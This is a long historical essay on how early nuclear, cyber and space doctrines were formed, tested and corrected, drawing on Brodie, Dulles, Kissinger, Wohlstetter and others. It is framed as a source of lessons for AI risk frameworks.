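# How Early Nuclear, Cyber and Space Doctrine Went Wrong and Was Corrected, and What This Means for AI Risk Frameworks

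## Three technologies and the evidence their strategists had

Most military doctrine, the principles by which armed forces decide how to fight and what to prepare for, grows out of past wars. But strategists, most of them American in the cases that follow, wrote doctrine for nuclear weapons, cyber operations and military space systems before anyone had fought the kind of war they were describing. Some of their principles held up and others failed, and it took anywhere from a couple of years to several decades to discover this. Researchers and companies working on artificial intelligence have likewise written theories of risk, and policies for containing it, for systems more capable than any they could examine at the time. The earlier cases can help show which kinds of early assumption go wrong and what it takes to find out.

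### The technologies and their first tests

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one bomb can destroy a city. The United States dropped the first on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, put sea power aside within days and started a book on the bomb. In its best-known chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that the speed of destruction was new. TNT and incendiaries could also destroy a city, but only through long campaigns, whereas a few aircraft could now do it in a day. He concluded that armed forces should exist from then on to avert wars.

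Brodie wrote while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, but his argument concerned a world with at least two nuclear powers, which he expected within five to ten years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. Brodie had found it hard to see how fear of retaliation could keep the bomb from being used in a major war without also preventing the war. In Korea, American and Chinese troops fought each other for nearly three years, and the United States did not use its bombs. China had no bombs, so the case is an imperfect test of Brodie's reasoning, but it was the first one available.

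Cyber operations are intrusions into other people's computer systems. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017) distinguishes exploitation, which gathers intelligence, from attack, which disrupts or destroys. The technical history starts in the 1970s with Creeper, the first worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), the first influential strategic text, forecast that "the side that knows more" would have decisive advantages in war.

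The first event that could test this is harder to name, because neither the online fighting in the Kosovo conflict of 1998–99 nor the attacks on Estonia in 2007 was a contest between two militaries. Some writers call Kosovo the first internet war, but Soesanto (2022) points out in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* that patriotic hackers did all the online fighting there. They sent infected emails to NATO officials, flooded NATO's mail servers with traffic and defaced American government websites. The attacks on Estonia were larger, but also consisted of floods of traffic.

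Military space systems are mostly satellites that photograph, listen, relay messages, guide navigation and warn of missile launches. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. A 1958 National Security Council paper, NSC 5814/1, set out the first comprehensive American space policy. Dickey (2020), an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, interprets the documents as showing that President Eisenhower wanted political and legal arrangements to protect reconnaissance satellites from interference. Later writers named this approach space sanctuary. There was some evidence from physical experiments, as both superpowers tested nuclear weapons in space before stopping by the autumn of 1963, according to an article from the American Historical Association. But Soviet tests of anti-satellite weapons in 1975 and 1976 changed American policy, and every major US space policy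 since has rejected sanctuary.

| Technology | Appeared | First influential doctrine | First event that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Brodie, 1946 | Soviet bomb test, 1949; Korean War, from 1950 |
| Cyber operations | Creeper worm, 1970s | Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993 | Kosovo, 1998–99, and Estonia, 2007, both partial |
| Military space | Sputnik, October 1957 | NSC 5814/1, 1958 | Soviet anti-satellite tests, 1975–76 |

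### The basic terms

*Developing a Foundational Spacepower Doctrine* (Hays, Rumbaugh and Gleason, 2020) uses the historian I. B. Holley's definition of doctrine as what an organisation has "officially believed and taught about the best way to conduct military affairs". Here the word also covers widely accepted but unofficial accounts, since scholars like Brodie were shaping nuclear thinking before any manual did. Early advocates of air power, for example, held that aircraft were inherently offensive and could decide wars, and that air forces therefore needed to be independent. These beliefs helped bring about a separate US Air Force in 1947 and drove its decisions for decades. Hays and colleagues add that doctrine is a kind of theory, and that a good one describes, explains and predicts. A doctrine can therefore be mistaken in the way a theory can.

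Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an opponent that they would lose more than they gain from it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, uses the first Gulf War as an illustration. The United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons, with an implied threat of punishment, and Iraq did not use them against the coalition. The warning may have worked, or Saddam may never have meant to use them. Deterrence is unusually hard to check because no attack happens in either case. *Dangerous Thresholds* also describes deterrence by denial, in which defences are good enough that an attack would gain nothing. It rates punishment backed by denial as more reliable than punishment alone, particularly when the opponent has more at stake than the country making the threat.

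A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can launch them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, made the distinction central to nuclear strategy. He observed that one outdated bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground. So a country can own a large arsenal and still lack second-strike capability, which he defined in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, as "the ability to strike back even after a well coordinated surprise attack".

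Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Suppose two countries are fighting over an island and one of them bombs an airfield on the other's mainland. If the attacker's leaders meant the raid as a warning, the escalation is deliberate. If they considered the airfield an acceptable target, but the enemy saw any raid on its homeland as crossing a threshold, the escalation is inadvertent. If a pilot bombed the airfield because he misread a map, the escalation is accidental. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends deterrence to prevent deliberate escalation, clear statements about thresholds to prevent inadvertent escalation, and training and firm rules of engagement to prevent accidents.

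Offence dominance is the claim that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending in a given domain. The political scientist Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, uses the term more loosely, for periods when conquest is easier than usual, because conquering is almost never easier than defending. He shows why the balance matters with an example of two rivals, one with twice the forces of the other, whose positions then reverse. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to win, the reversal changes little, since neither side can conquer the other before or after it. If one and a half to one is enough, the reversal turns the likely conqueror into the likely victim, so each side has reason to strike while it is ahead.

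Van Evera argues that believing in offence dominance raises the same dangers as actual offence dominance, because states act on what they believe, and he finds the belief more often mistaken than correct. The belief became common among policymakers dealing with cyberspace, but Slayton complains in a Belfer Center brief that they had neither clearly defined the offence-defence balance nor measured it. She would compare the benefits and costs to each side of a specific operation between specific adversaries. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean towards the view that offence has the advantage but have reached no consensus.

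### Why theory came first

Most of these arguments could not be settled without a war. Hiroshima was a poor guide. Brodie noted that Japan was already strategically beaten in August 1945 and could not retaliate in kind, so the bombing revealed a good deal about blast but almost nothing about a war between two countries that both had the bomb. Peacetime trials had limits too. For the summer of 1946, the US Navy planned to expose some ninety-seven vessels to atomic explosions. Brodie expected the trial to help determine how widely ships should disperse, but not whether sea power still mattered, because a country that had lost its cities and factories might have little use for even an intact fleet.

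The same gap has lasted much longer in the other two domains. Hays and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there had been no actual conflict in space, so trial and error could not help the US Space Force choose which systems and missions to favour. In April 2022, Soesanto still gave the absence of fighting between militaries in cyberspace as a main reason theory had progressed slowly. Yet he counted 759 publications touching on cyber deterrence in 2018 alone, in a field he describes as treading water for a decade.

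Secrecy kept even the available evidence from theorists. In the clearest case, P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel prize-winning physicist who had analysed military operations during the war, wrote in a 1956 book on atomic weapons that it was "fairly safe to disregard" the chance that some secret invention had changed the military picture. A few pages later he called it unlikely that the Americans had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, but they had. Two years later, Wohlstetter wrote that he thought this hidden fact undid Blackett's calculations and much of his optimism about nuclear stability.

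Classification has also distorted the history of doctrine. David Lupton, an Air Force officer who wrote an influential 1988 book on space warfare, dated the end of the sanctuary policy to the mid-1980s. Declassified papers show that it ended in 1976, and Dickey attributes the mistake partly to how little of the policy Lupton could discuss in public. In cyber operations, Soesanto adds, outside scholars had so little information that they imported ideas from other fields. Van Evera argues that secrecy also does harm inside government, because critics cannot challenge the premises of a plan that only a small circle knows about.

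Opponents hid their forces, and the Soviet Union could do so far better than a democracy could. Wohlstetter warned against assuming that uncertainty weighed equally on both sides, since an attacker chooses the time and circumstances. To learn what the Soviets had, Eisenhower secretly made peacetime reconnaissance a national priority in November 1954 and approved the high-flying U-2 aircraft. By the following year his advisers were extending the idea to satellites, and after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in 1960 he relied more on them. The first American space doctrine was therefore largely a policy for protecting the satellites that would give nuclear strategists facts about Soviet forces.

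### What an early doctrine can get wrong

Strategists can be wrong about facts, such as how many missiles the enemy has or how many bases their own side has. The columnist Joseph Alsop argued that a surprise attack on the American bomber force was infeasible because the attacker would have to hit at least 400 bases in NATO countries. Wohlstetter put the number at less than a tenth of that. Such errors are the easiest to correct, because anyone with access can count.

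A claim about causes is harder to test. Many eminent people in the 1950s believed that once two hostile powers both had nuclear weapons, deterrence would follow more or less automatically. Wohlstetter disagreed, arguing that deterrence depends on the ability to hit back after an attack. Photographs cannot settle this disagreement, which requires analysis of what an attacker could do and, where it exists, evidence of what leaders actually feared.

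Forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Wohlstetter's colleagues did this for early claims about missiles and aircraft and found large errors. Nearly all the errors were optimistic, and they were largest where the least was known. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957.

A doctrine also contains judgements about which risks to accept, and people often mistake these for beliefs about facts. Dickey's documents show that Air Force leaders were arguing for weapons in orbit as early as 1958 and that Eisenhower knew the Soviets might attack satellites, contrary to the suggestion critics sometimes make that officials once thought space was safe. Eisenhower still chose law, diplomacy and quiet because he cared most about keeping reconnaissance legitimate. His policy had never rested on a belief that space was peaceful, so the Soviet tests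 of the 1970s made it riskier to maintain but did not prove such a belief wrong.

An assumption counts as an error if later evidence contradicts it, even if it was reasonable at the time. Blackett, for example, reasoned capably from what the public knew and was wrong. The rule applies to the assumptions behind a judgement about risk, but not to the judgement itself. A writer who made errors may still have had good foresight overall. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) grants that Brodie made some incorrect predictions but rates nobody more prescient about the nuclear future.

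An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change what the doctrine recommends. Brodie thought it almost preposterous that the victim of an atomic attack might not know who had launched it, which was reasonable when there were only two or three great powers. His whole scheme of retaliation depends on the victim knowing who attacked, so the assumption is load-bearing. Anyone applying the scheme to computer networks has to ask whether the assumption still holds, because attackers there can work through machines belonging to strangers.

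Several kinds of evidence have exposed errors in these doctrines. Calculation can show, before any attack, that a force would not survive one. Reconnaissance replaces guesses about an opponent's arsenal with counts. Physical tests reveal effects that designers did not foresee, such as fallout or debris in orbit, while war games and survey experiments show how people respond to decisions that no one has yet had to make. Crises, accidents and false alarms show how leaders and machinery behave under strain. Records of actual operations show whether attackers achieved what they were supposed to, and for artificial intelligence the nearest equivalents are laboratory experiments on models and the behaviour of systems already in use. Archives can show what the other side actually possessed and feared, but they usually open last, often after the officials who wrote the doctrine have retired.

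## The first doctrines, deduced or borrowed

Nuclear strategists had two bombed cities to study and deduced most of the rest from the physical properties of the weapon. Writers on cyber operations and military space had even less evidence, and they relied more on comparisons with nuclear deterrence, Pearl Harbor, navies and air forces. But an American Secretary of State also used analogy when he defended his nuclear policy by comparing it to a town's policing, and some claims about computer networks were deduced from how engineers had built them. Deduction and analogy tend to fail in different places, and following each argument step by step makes the weak points easier to see.

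### Deterrence from first principles

In November 1945 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors". He thought surprise and terror were as much a part of it as the fissionable material. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation, an assumption Oppenheimer had not stated. Brodie developed his own doctrine by working out what happens if the attacker does have reason to fear it.

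Brodie reasoned that between one and ten atomic bombs could destroy any city, and that existing bombers could reach the cities of any great power if their crews flew one way. He rejected the public reassurance from Admiral Nimitz and President Truman that every new weapon eventually meets a counter-weapon. Past counters had only reduced the damage, he argued, and that would no longer be enough. On 28 August 1944, the best day of London's defence against the German V-1 flying bomb, the defenders shot down 97 of 101. If the other four had been atomic bombs, Londoners would not have considered the defence a success. A lead in numbers would not help much either, because if 2,000 bombs could wreck either country's economy, a country with 6,000 would hardly be safer than a rival with 2,000.

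Under these conditions, a country that struck first would destroy its enemy's cities only hours or days before losing its own, which was not much of an advantage. Even if it were sure to win, it would suffer greater losses than any defeated nation ever had. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it, or just the attacker's belief in one, was enough, because "the prediction is more important than the fact". So the most urgent task for the United States was to guarantee that it could retaliate.

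Brodie then described a force that could do this after the country had lost its cities. It would be spread over many large, widely separated reservations, with its bombs underground where possible and an independent communications network. Its commander would need authority to act alone once he had established that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the supreme command might be dead. The other forces would have to fight with the men and equipment they had on the first day, and Brodie complained that generals were still planning for a small peacetime army that would expand slowly after war broke out. He also noted, almost in passing, that a fleet armed with atomic bombs would be good for retaliation, since an enemy cannot plot its position on a map.

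Much of this has held up. No country has a defence that could stop a large nuclear attack, and both superpowers put a good part of their arsenals in submarines, for the reason Brodie gave. He also saw that the bomb might prevent direct attacks on great powers without preventing the crises that lead to wars. Hitler had taken territory without fighting by exploiting other countries' horror of war, and Brodie thought nuclear weapons might encourage more such blackmail. Political scientists later called a similar idea the stability-instability paradox, and a fair amount of the Cold War fits it.

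His central claim was that the bomb would inhibit aggression if governments made retaliation as nearly certain as possible. Many later writers accepted the conclusion but forgot the condition until calculations showed that bomber bases were vulnerable.

### Massive retaliation

The Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953 with both a strategic and a budget problem. A year later, in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1954) put the cost of American security at more than $50 billion a year, with projected deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. He blamed the habit of meeting each attack where it happened. If the enemy could choose the time, place and method of fighting, the United States had to be ready for war in the Arctic and the tropics, on land, at sea and in the air, with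 old weapons and new ones. His alternative, massive retaliation, was to rely mainly on a great capacity to retaliate at places and by means that the United States would choose.

Dulles compared it to home security. People lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every home, because the community can punish burglars well enough to discourage most of them. Likewise, allies would keep some local defences, which he said would always be important, but American striking power would do most of the deterring.

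Unlike a burglar facing the police, the Soviet Union could retaliate. It had atomic bombs and had tested its first thermonuclear device five months before the speech. Brodie's reasoning applies to the country making the threat as well as to the aggressor. If no victory is worth the loss of one's own cities, defending a distant ally against a small attack may not be worth it either, and the opponent can work this out. Massive retaliation could therefore succeed only if the opponent believed that the United States would risk enormous losses over limited stakes.

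Dulles cited Korea as evidence that such threats work. He said the fighting had stopped because the aggressor faced the possibility of it spreading beyond the limits he had chosen. But the armistice was less than six months old, and Dulles had no access to the deliberations in Beijing or Moscow. Stalin's death four months before the armistice is at least a competing explanation.

Within weeks of the speech, Dulles told journalists that he had never said the United States *would* retaliate instantly, and that the essential thing was to have the capacity, TIME's *STRATEGY* reported. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a critical reading of the speech, assumes instead that he meant precisely what he said, including that the basic decision was to depend mainly on instant retaliation. The wording matters because a promise to retaliate was hard to believe, while a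 claim to have the capacity was believable, but the Soviet Union could not learn from it which attacks would bring retaliation. A defender could argue that this doubt was itself a deterrent, and perhaps it was, but nobody in 1954 could have shown it.

### Limited nuclear war

The best-known attempt to escape this difficulty was Henry Kissinger's 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. Kissinger, then an academic at Harvard, drew on a Council on Foreign Relations study group that included McGeorge Bundy and Paul Nitze, both influential in later administrations (Arms Control Wonk, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, 2010).

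Kissinger began by observing that the more powerful weapons become, the less willing governments are to use them. If the United States could threaten only all-out war, the Soviet Union could keep each of its moves too small to justify one, and Washington would repeatedly have to choose between catastrophe and giving way. The advantage in such a contest lies with the side that can leave the other to decide whether to start an all-out war. He concluded that the United States needed forces that could fight limited wars, including limited nuclear ones, and a well-protected retaliatory force that made an all-out attack pointless. Gyamba (2026) emphasises how far this departed from American habit. Fighting for total victory had served the country well in earlier decades, but with nuclear weapons it would do more damage than any political goal could justify.

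Kissinger argued that a nuclear war could stay limited because both sides would have an overwhelming interest in preventing it from spreading. He pictured small, self-contained units moving by air, with no stable front and no use for very large bombs. He suggested that the two governments might spare each other's strategic bomber bases and all towns above a certain size, or beyond a certain distance from the fighting. The United States could announce its own limits in advance to give the Soviet Union a reason to try them. He also expected the Americans to be better at this kind of war, because it would reward personal initiative, which he thought the Soviet system discouraged.

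Brodie had considered the same weapon in 1946 and reached the opposite conclusion. Since any use of the bomb would invite reprisals in kind, he thought no country would be stupid enough to use only a few, and that an opening attack would involve hundreds or more likely thousands. Each man's conclusion follows from his assumption about how an opponent would respond, which no fact about the bomb can settle. Brodie assumed that the reprisal would be unrestrained however small the first attack, while Kissinger assumed that an opponent would respond to a restrained attack with similar restraint.

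Kissinger's own book contains reasons to doubt his scheme. He recognised that restraint is psychological and lasts only while both governments prefer the likely result of the limited war to an all-out one. Pressure to escalate therefore builds on the losing side as the other side approaches victory. He also reported that Soviet propaganda endlessly repeated that there was no such thing as limited nuclear war. He interpreted this as an attempt to narrow American choices, and he may have been right. But his scheme depended on Soviet leaders recognising the limits, and he was explaining away some of the little evidence anyone had about whether they would.

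William Kaufmann, in a 1958 review that Arms Control Wonk quotes, complained that Kissinger had also not considered whether voters and allies would tolerate the use of nuclear weapons. He also wrote that Kissinger had treated the controversies over fallout and testing as if no real political forces lay behind them. Kissinger later backed away from the idea that a limited nuclear war could be contained, according to TIME's *KISSINGER*. But his argument that massive retaliation was irrational eventually became American policy, when flexible response replaced massive retaliation in the 1960s.

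### Nuclear ideas in computer networks

Arquilla and Ronfeldt took their models from much older wars. In 1993 they used "cyberwar" to mean warfare organised around information, in which an army has a better picture of the battle than its opponent and disrupts the opponent's communications. Their favourite example was the Mongol cavalry, whose mounted couriers let commanders coordinate widely separated columns and defeat larger armies. They also compared cyberwar to the German blitzkrieg, which succeeded partly because of radios and new forms of organisation. Their concept had little to do with hacking, and later writers mostly kept the word but dropped the argument about how armies should organise. Arquilla and Ronfeldt used a different word, "netwar", for struggles over what a whole population knows or believes. That idea describes the disinformation campaigns of the 2010s better than most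 of what people wrote about cyberspace in between.

Politicians took up the image of Pearl Harbor. In 1991 Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, told a congressional committee that poorly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, used the image in October 2012 to warn that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies and shut down the power grid. The comparison is right about the lack of preparation, but it also suggests a single massive surprise attack and assumes that an opponent able to launch one would have a reason to. In 1941 Japan wanted the American fleet out of action while it seized south-east Asia. A blackout gives an attacker much less time, because the power comes back on, so the attacker would need to follow it quickly with something else.

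The essays in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, edited by Perkovich and Levite (2017), show how unsettled the question remained. One chapter argues that a digital Pearl Harbor makes sense and is possible. Another, by a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command and two co-authors, observes that nobody had yet been killed by a cyber capability. This does not refute a warning about the future, but twenty-six years had passed since Schwartau's testimony. In a third chapter, Arquilla proposes a different analogy from the same war. Early in 1942, American coastal towns left their lights on at night, and German submarines sank ships silhouetted against them. The losses were steady and came from neglecting simple precautions.

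Cyber policy took the idea of deterrence by threatened retaliation from nuclear theory with little change. The American government's *International Strategy for Cyberspace* of 2011 reserved the right to answer hostile acts with all necessary means, including military force. Brodie could assume that the victim would know whom to punish, but Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, in effect admitted in a 2010 newspaper article that this condition for retaliation did not yet exist in cyberspace. He urged the United States to apply its Cold War experience of deterrence there, and also to re-engineer the internet so that investigators could work out who had attacked and from where.

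Two further conditions are harder to notice because nuclear weapons meet them so easily. The first is that an attack must be recognizable. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an intruder in a network may be spying or preparing an attack, and the early stages look much the same. Michael Warner, the historian of US Cyber Command, says in Perkovich and Levite's volume that what people call cyber is, in an important sense, intelligence. The second condition is that a government must be able to show that its threat is real without losing the ability to carry it out. A country can parade a missile and still have it, but if it reveals the software flaw that its attack would exploit, the opponent can fix the flaw.

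William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, argued in 2010 that the offence had the upper hand in cyberspace because the internet's designers had put openness and easy expansion ahead of security. He thought a dozen determined programmers could threaten the American military's global logistics network if they found a weakness to exploit. Lynn borrowed only part of nuclear doctrine. Because attackers are hard to identify, he argued that the Cold War model of assured retaliation did not apply, and that deterrence would have to rest mainly on denying attackers any benefit.

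Lynn's claim resembles Brodie's point about the V-1, that an attacker needs only a few successes. Brodie's conclusion depends on how much damage each success does, and four atomic bombs would have been too many for London. Most network intrusions do far less damage, and defenders can often find the intruder later or restore what they have lost. An imperfect defence may therefore be very useful in a computer network even though it is of little use against nuclear weapons.

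Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in government, raised doubts of this kind in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011). He noted that cyber attacks cannot cause sudden annihilation, that attackers can inflict damage gradually, and that the actors include criminals and private groups as well as states. Barriers to entry are low, and private companies own most of the networks. He estimated that thinking about cyberspace was at about the stage nuclear strategy had reached in 1950. He still found the nuclear past instructive, but mainly as a record of how strategists learn. Their early theories had lacked adequate evidence, new technology kept making their plans obsolete, and they came to see that deterrence involves more than retaliation. Nye's doubts have proved sounder than the analogy. The main American approach since 2018, persistent engagement,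 relies on contesting opponents continuously instead of waiting to punish them.

### Air and sea power in orbit

The earliest disagreement about space was over whether it legally resembled airspace, which each country controls above its own territory, or the high seas, which ships of any nation may cross. A reconnaissance satellite would be trespassing under the first comparison but not under the second. Eisenhower's officials preferred the comparison with the sea. A National Security Council paper of May 1955 suggested that a small scientific satellite would test the principle of "freedom of space". Sputnik tested it first, crossing the United States and many other countries without formal protest. Within days, Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the Americans a good turn.

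This borrowed doctrine worked, at least for Eisenhower's purpose. States came to accept satellites passing overhead, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made free use of space a rule of international law. It helped that the analogy between space and the sea suited both superpowers, because the analogy alone could not have stopped anyone from shooting at a satellite.

The armed forces drew on different comparisons. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of outer space in American foreign policy, describes how writers on space revived the ideas of the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who had linked sea power to national greatness, and the geographer Halford Mackinder, who had argued that control of central Eurasia could lead to control of the world. Many officers came to think that key points in space would matter as much as the waterways the British navy had once controlled, and a slogan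 spread that control of space meant control of Earth.

Early thinking about space borrowed from the military idea of high ground as well as from the sea. In 1948 the astronomer Robert Richardson wrote in *Collier's* magazine that bombarding Earth from the Moon, where gravity is one-sixth as strong, would be like throwing rocks downhill. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun spent the following years promoting a space station that could drop nuclear weapons, and dismissed doubters as people who look at a doughnut and see only the hole.

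Von Braun's own figures show how orbit differs from a hill. An object released from a satellite keeps orbiting beside it instead of falling, so his missile had to fire backwards and lose about 1,600 feet per second, some 6 or 7 per cent of its orbital speed, before it would enter the atmosphere. A station in orbit also passes over any given target only at certain times, and an enemy can predict when and where. Critics called it a sitting duck. Orbit turned out to share a hill's advantage for seeing a long way much more than its advantage for attacking downwards. Satellites have been invaluable for watching, listening and relaying messages. Eisenhower's National Security Council judged bombing from orbit inefficient and costly compared with missiles launched from land or submarines, and Earth remained the cheapest place to launch nuclear weapons from throughout the Cold War.

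Project Horizon, an Army plan of 1959, combined the idea of holding the high ground with nuclear deterrence. It described a base on the Moon for up to twelve men, with living quarters, laboratories, a nuclear reactor and launch stations. The Army's planners estimated that construction could begin as early as 1964 and take as little as two years. They argued that military power on the Moon would be a strong deterrent because an enemy would find it extremely difficult to destroy. They also warned that the Soviets could block American landings if they arrived first, and asked for the same priority the Manhattan Project had received.

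The deterrence argument is sound as far as it goes. It is the second-strike argument, with distance protecting the weapons instead of concrete or seawater. Retaliation from the Moon would be slow, since the Apollo crews later needed about three days for the trip, but on Brodie's reasoning it could still deter, because an attacker who expects to lose its cities gains little if it loses them late. The planners did not establish that the Moon was a better hiding place than the alternatives. The first American submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in 1960, which was far easier than basing missiles on the Moon. The case for arriving first also assumed, without saying so, that the Moon was territory worth holding, like a strait or an island base. But Mahan's navies protected their own country's trade and cut off the enemy's, and in 1959 there was no trade in space.

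The government never built Horizon. It also cancelled a satellite interceptor, a military space plane and a military orbiting laboratory during the 1960s. *The Province of All Mankind* gives money and technology as reasons, but puts as much weight on the widespread view, inside and outside government, that peace meant keeping weapons out of space.

David Lupton's 1988 book *On Space Warfare* sorted these competing ideas into four schools, and writers on the subject still use the names. The sanctuary school holds that satellites are most valuable for seeing inside other countries, which steadies relations between nuclear powers and makes arms treaties possible to verify, and that weapons in orbit would put this at risk. The survivability school holds that commanders can use satellites but should not depend on them in a major war, because satellites follow predictable paths and cannot hide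 easily. The high-ground school expects forces in space to decide wars on Earth, above all by shooting down ballistic missiles and so ending the reliance on mutual threats of destruction. Lupton favoured the control school, which compares space with the sea and the air. It holds that a country needs to be able to use space in wartime and deny its use to an enemy, but should not expect space forces to win the war alone.

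The analogy between control of space and control of the sea is the most modest of the analogies and in several ways the most persuasive, but it assumes that the area fought over stays usable after the battle. Sailors can take this for granted because a sunken ship goes to the bottom and leaves the sea above it as navigable as before. Anyone planning to fight for control of space has to assume the same of orbit.

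### What each method can establish

Deduction works best on what a weapon makes impossible. Brodie could show without a war that a defence that stops nine bombers out of ten does not save the cities, and that an army cannot expand once it has lost the factories that were to equip it. His argument about what governments would choose was weaker. He judged that people in the 1930s had dreaded war more than ever before, even without the bomb, yet this dread had deterred no one. He explained that irresponsible dictators and their general staffs had expected aggression to bring them few losses, and that the bomb could end that belief, at least among a mad ruler's military supporters. This explanation is reasonable, but it is a claim about psychology, which the bomb's physical properties cannot confirm. In any of these doctrines, it helps to find the sentence where the argument moves from what a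 weapon can do to what someone will do. In Dulles's speech that is the claim about Korea, and in Kissinger's book it is the shared interest in restraint.

Analogies are harder to examine because each one refers to a real event and so feels like evidence. Perkovich and Levite spoke with senior officials in seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and repeatedly heard historical analogies, some apt and some not. They illustrate the damage with a well-known sequence. President Johnson justified the war in Vietnam with the lesson of Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler, and Vietnam then became the standard warning against intervention. In the 2015 argument over Iran's nuclear programme, opponents of the agreement cited Munich and supporters cited the invasion of Iraq. Almost any policy has some precedent, so a precedent alone shows very little.

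An analogy can show that something is possible and suggest new questions. To conclude more from it, one has to identify what produced the original result and check whether it is present in the new case. Eisenhower's comparison of space with the high seas passes this test fairly well, because freedom of the seas rests on many countries wanting to cross them, and both superpowers wanted to cross space. The comparison between cyber and nuclear deterrence does badly, because the physical premises of nuclear deterrence, such as certain and unbearable damage, did not hold for cyber. Nuclear deterrence was also itself a deduction in 1946, and it remained partly untested decades later. It included untested claims about how leaders behave, which cyber strategists copied.

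The doctrines depend on all ten assumptions below, some of which they state openly. The others become apparent only when one asks what the doctrine would recommend without them.

| Domain | Assumption | Who relied on it | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Enough of a country's nuclear force will survive a surprise attack to retaliate | Brodie, as a condition; many later writers, as a fact | Possessing bombs may invite a first strike |
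| Nuclear | A country that uses nuclear weapons will use them in large numbers from the start | Brodie | Governments need plans for small nuclear attacks |
| Nuclear | Opponents will believe a threat of massive retaliation against a local attack | Dulles | Allies need strong local defences |
| Nuclear | Both sides will recognise and keep to limits once nuclear fighting starts | Kissinger | A limited nuclear war is a route to an all-out one |
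| Cyber | The victim can identify the attacker in time to retaliate | Advocates of cyber deterrence | Threats of punishment have no clear target |
| Cyber | The main danger is a single massive surprise attack | Schwartau, Panetta | Defenders should prepare for constant smaller losses |
| Cyber | Attacking is easier or cheaper than defending | Lynn | Spending on defence brings larger returns |
| Space | Other countries will tolerate satellites overhead and leave them alone | Eisenhower, the sanctuary school | Satellites need protection or substitutes |
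| Space | Holding orbit or the Moon gives a decisive military advantage on Earth | Von Braun, Project Horizon, the high-ground school | Weapons on Earth can do the same work more cheaply |
| Space | Orbit remains usable after a battle there, as the sea does | The control school | Winning a fight in space may destroy what the winner fought for |

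## Calculation and reconnaissance: vulnerable bomber bases and the missile gap

Brodie had said that deterrence required enough bombers to survive an attack and strike back. For much of the next decade, American officials worried instead about having more and better bombers than the Soviet Union, and when the Soviets displayed a new aircraft, they usually responded with a crash programme to build something similar. Most people assumed that a superior force would deter. RAND analysts tested this assumption by calculating how much of the force would survive a Soviet attack, and were alarmed by the result. But the calculation depended on the number of Soviet weapons, which nobody in Washington knew, and official estimates were far too high until satellites began photographing suspected missile sites.

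### Where to put the bombers

RAND began its study of bomber bases in 1951 in response to questions from the Air Staff, and by 1953 its analysts were briefing their results throughout the Air Force. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) documented the full argument. It covered the bombers that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range bombing arm, expected to have in 1956: about 1,600 B-47 jets, including the reconnaissance version, some 300 older and larger B-36s, and one wing of new B-52s.

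In peacetime most of the force would be stationed at 30 bases in the United States. A B-47 could fly out about 1,750 nautical miles and return without refuelling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from those bases. So when war began, nearly all the B-47s would move to about 70 bases overseas, fighting from roughly half of them and using the rest as stopping points.

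A base near the Soviet border is close to the targets and to the best places to enter Soviet airspace, but it is also far from American supplies and close to the enemy's bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated the costs of the alternatives. Using tanker aircraft to extend the B-47's reach to 3,600 miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles raised the cost tenfold. Keeping a bomber wing overseas in peacetime cost at least 50 per cent more than keeping it at home. An overseas base used solely to refuel passing bombers added only about 15 per cent.

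They then compared four ways of basing the same aircraft: at bases close to the Soviet Union, at bases a middle distance away, in the United States with refuelling from tankers in the air, and in the United States with brief refuelling stops at overseas bases. For each, they calculated the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers were attacking SAC. The cost included tankers, supplies, base defences, and bombers lost in the air or on the ground. Each system could use the routes that suited it best, and the Soviets could rearrange their fighters to exploit its weaknesses.

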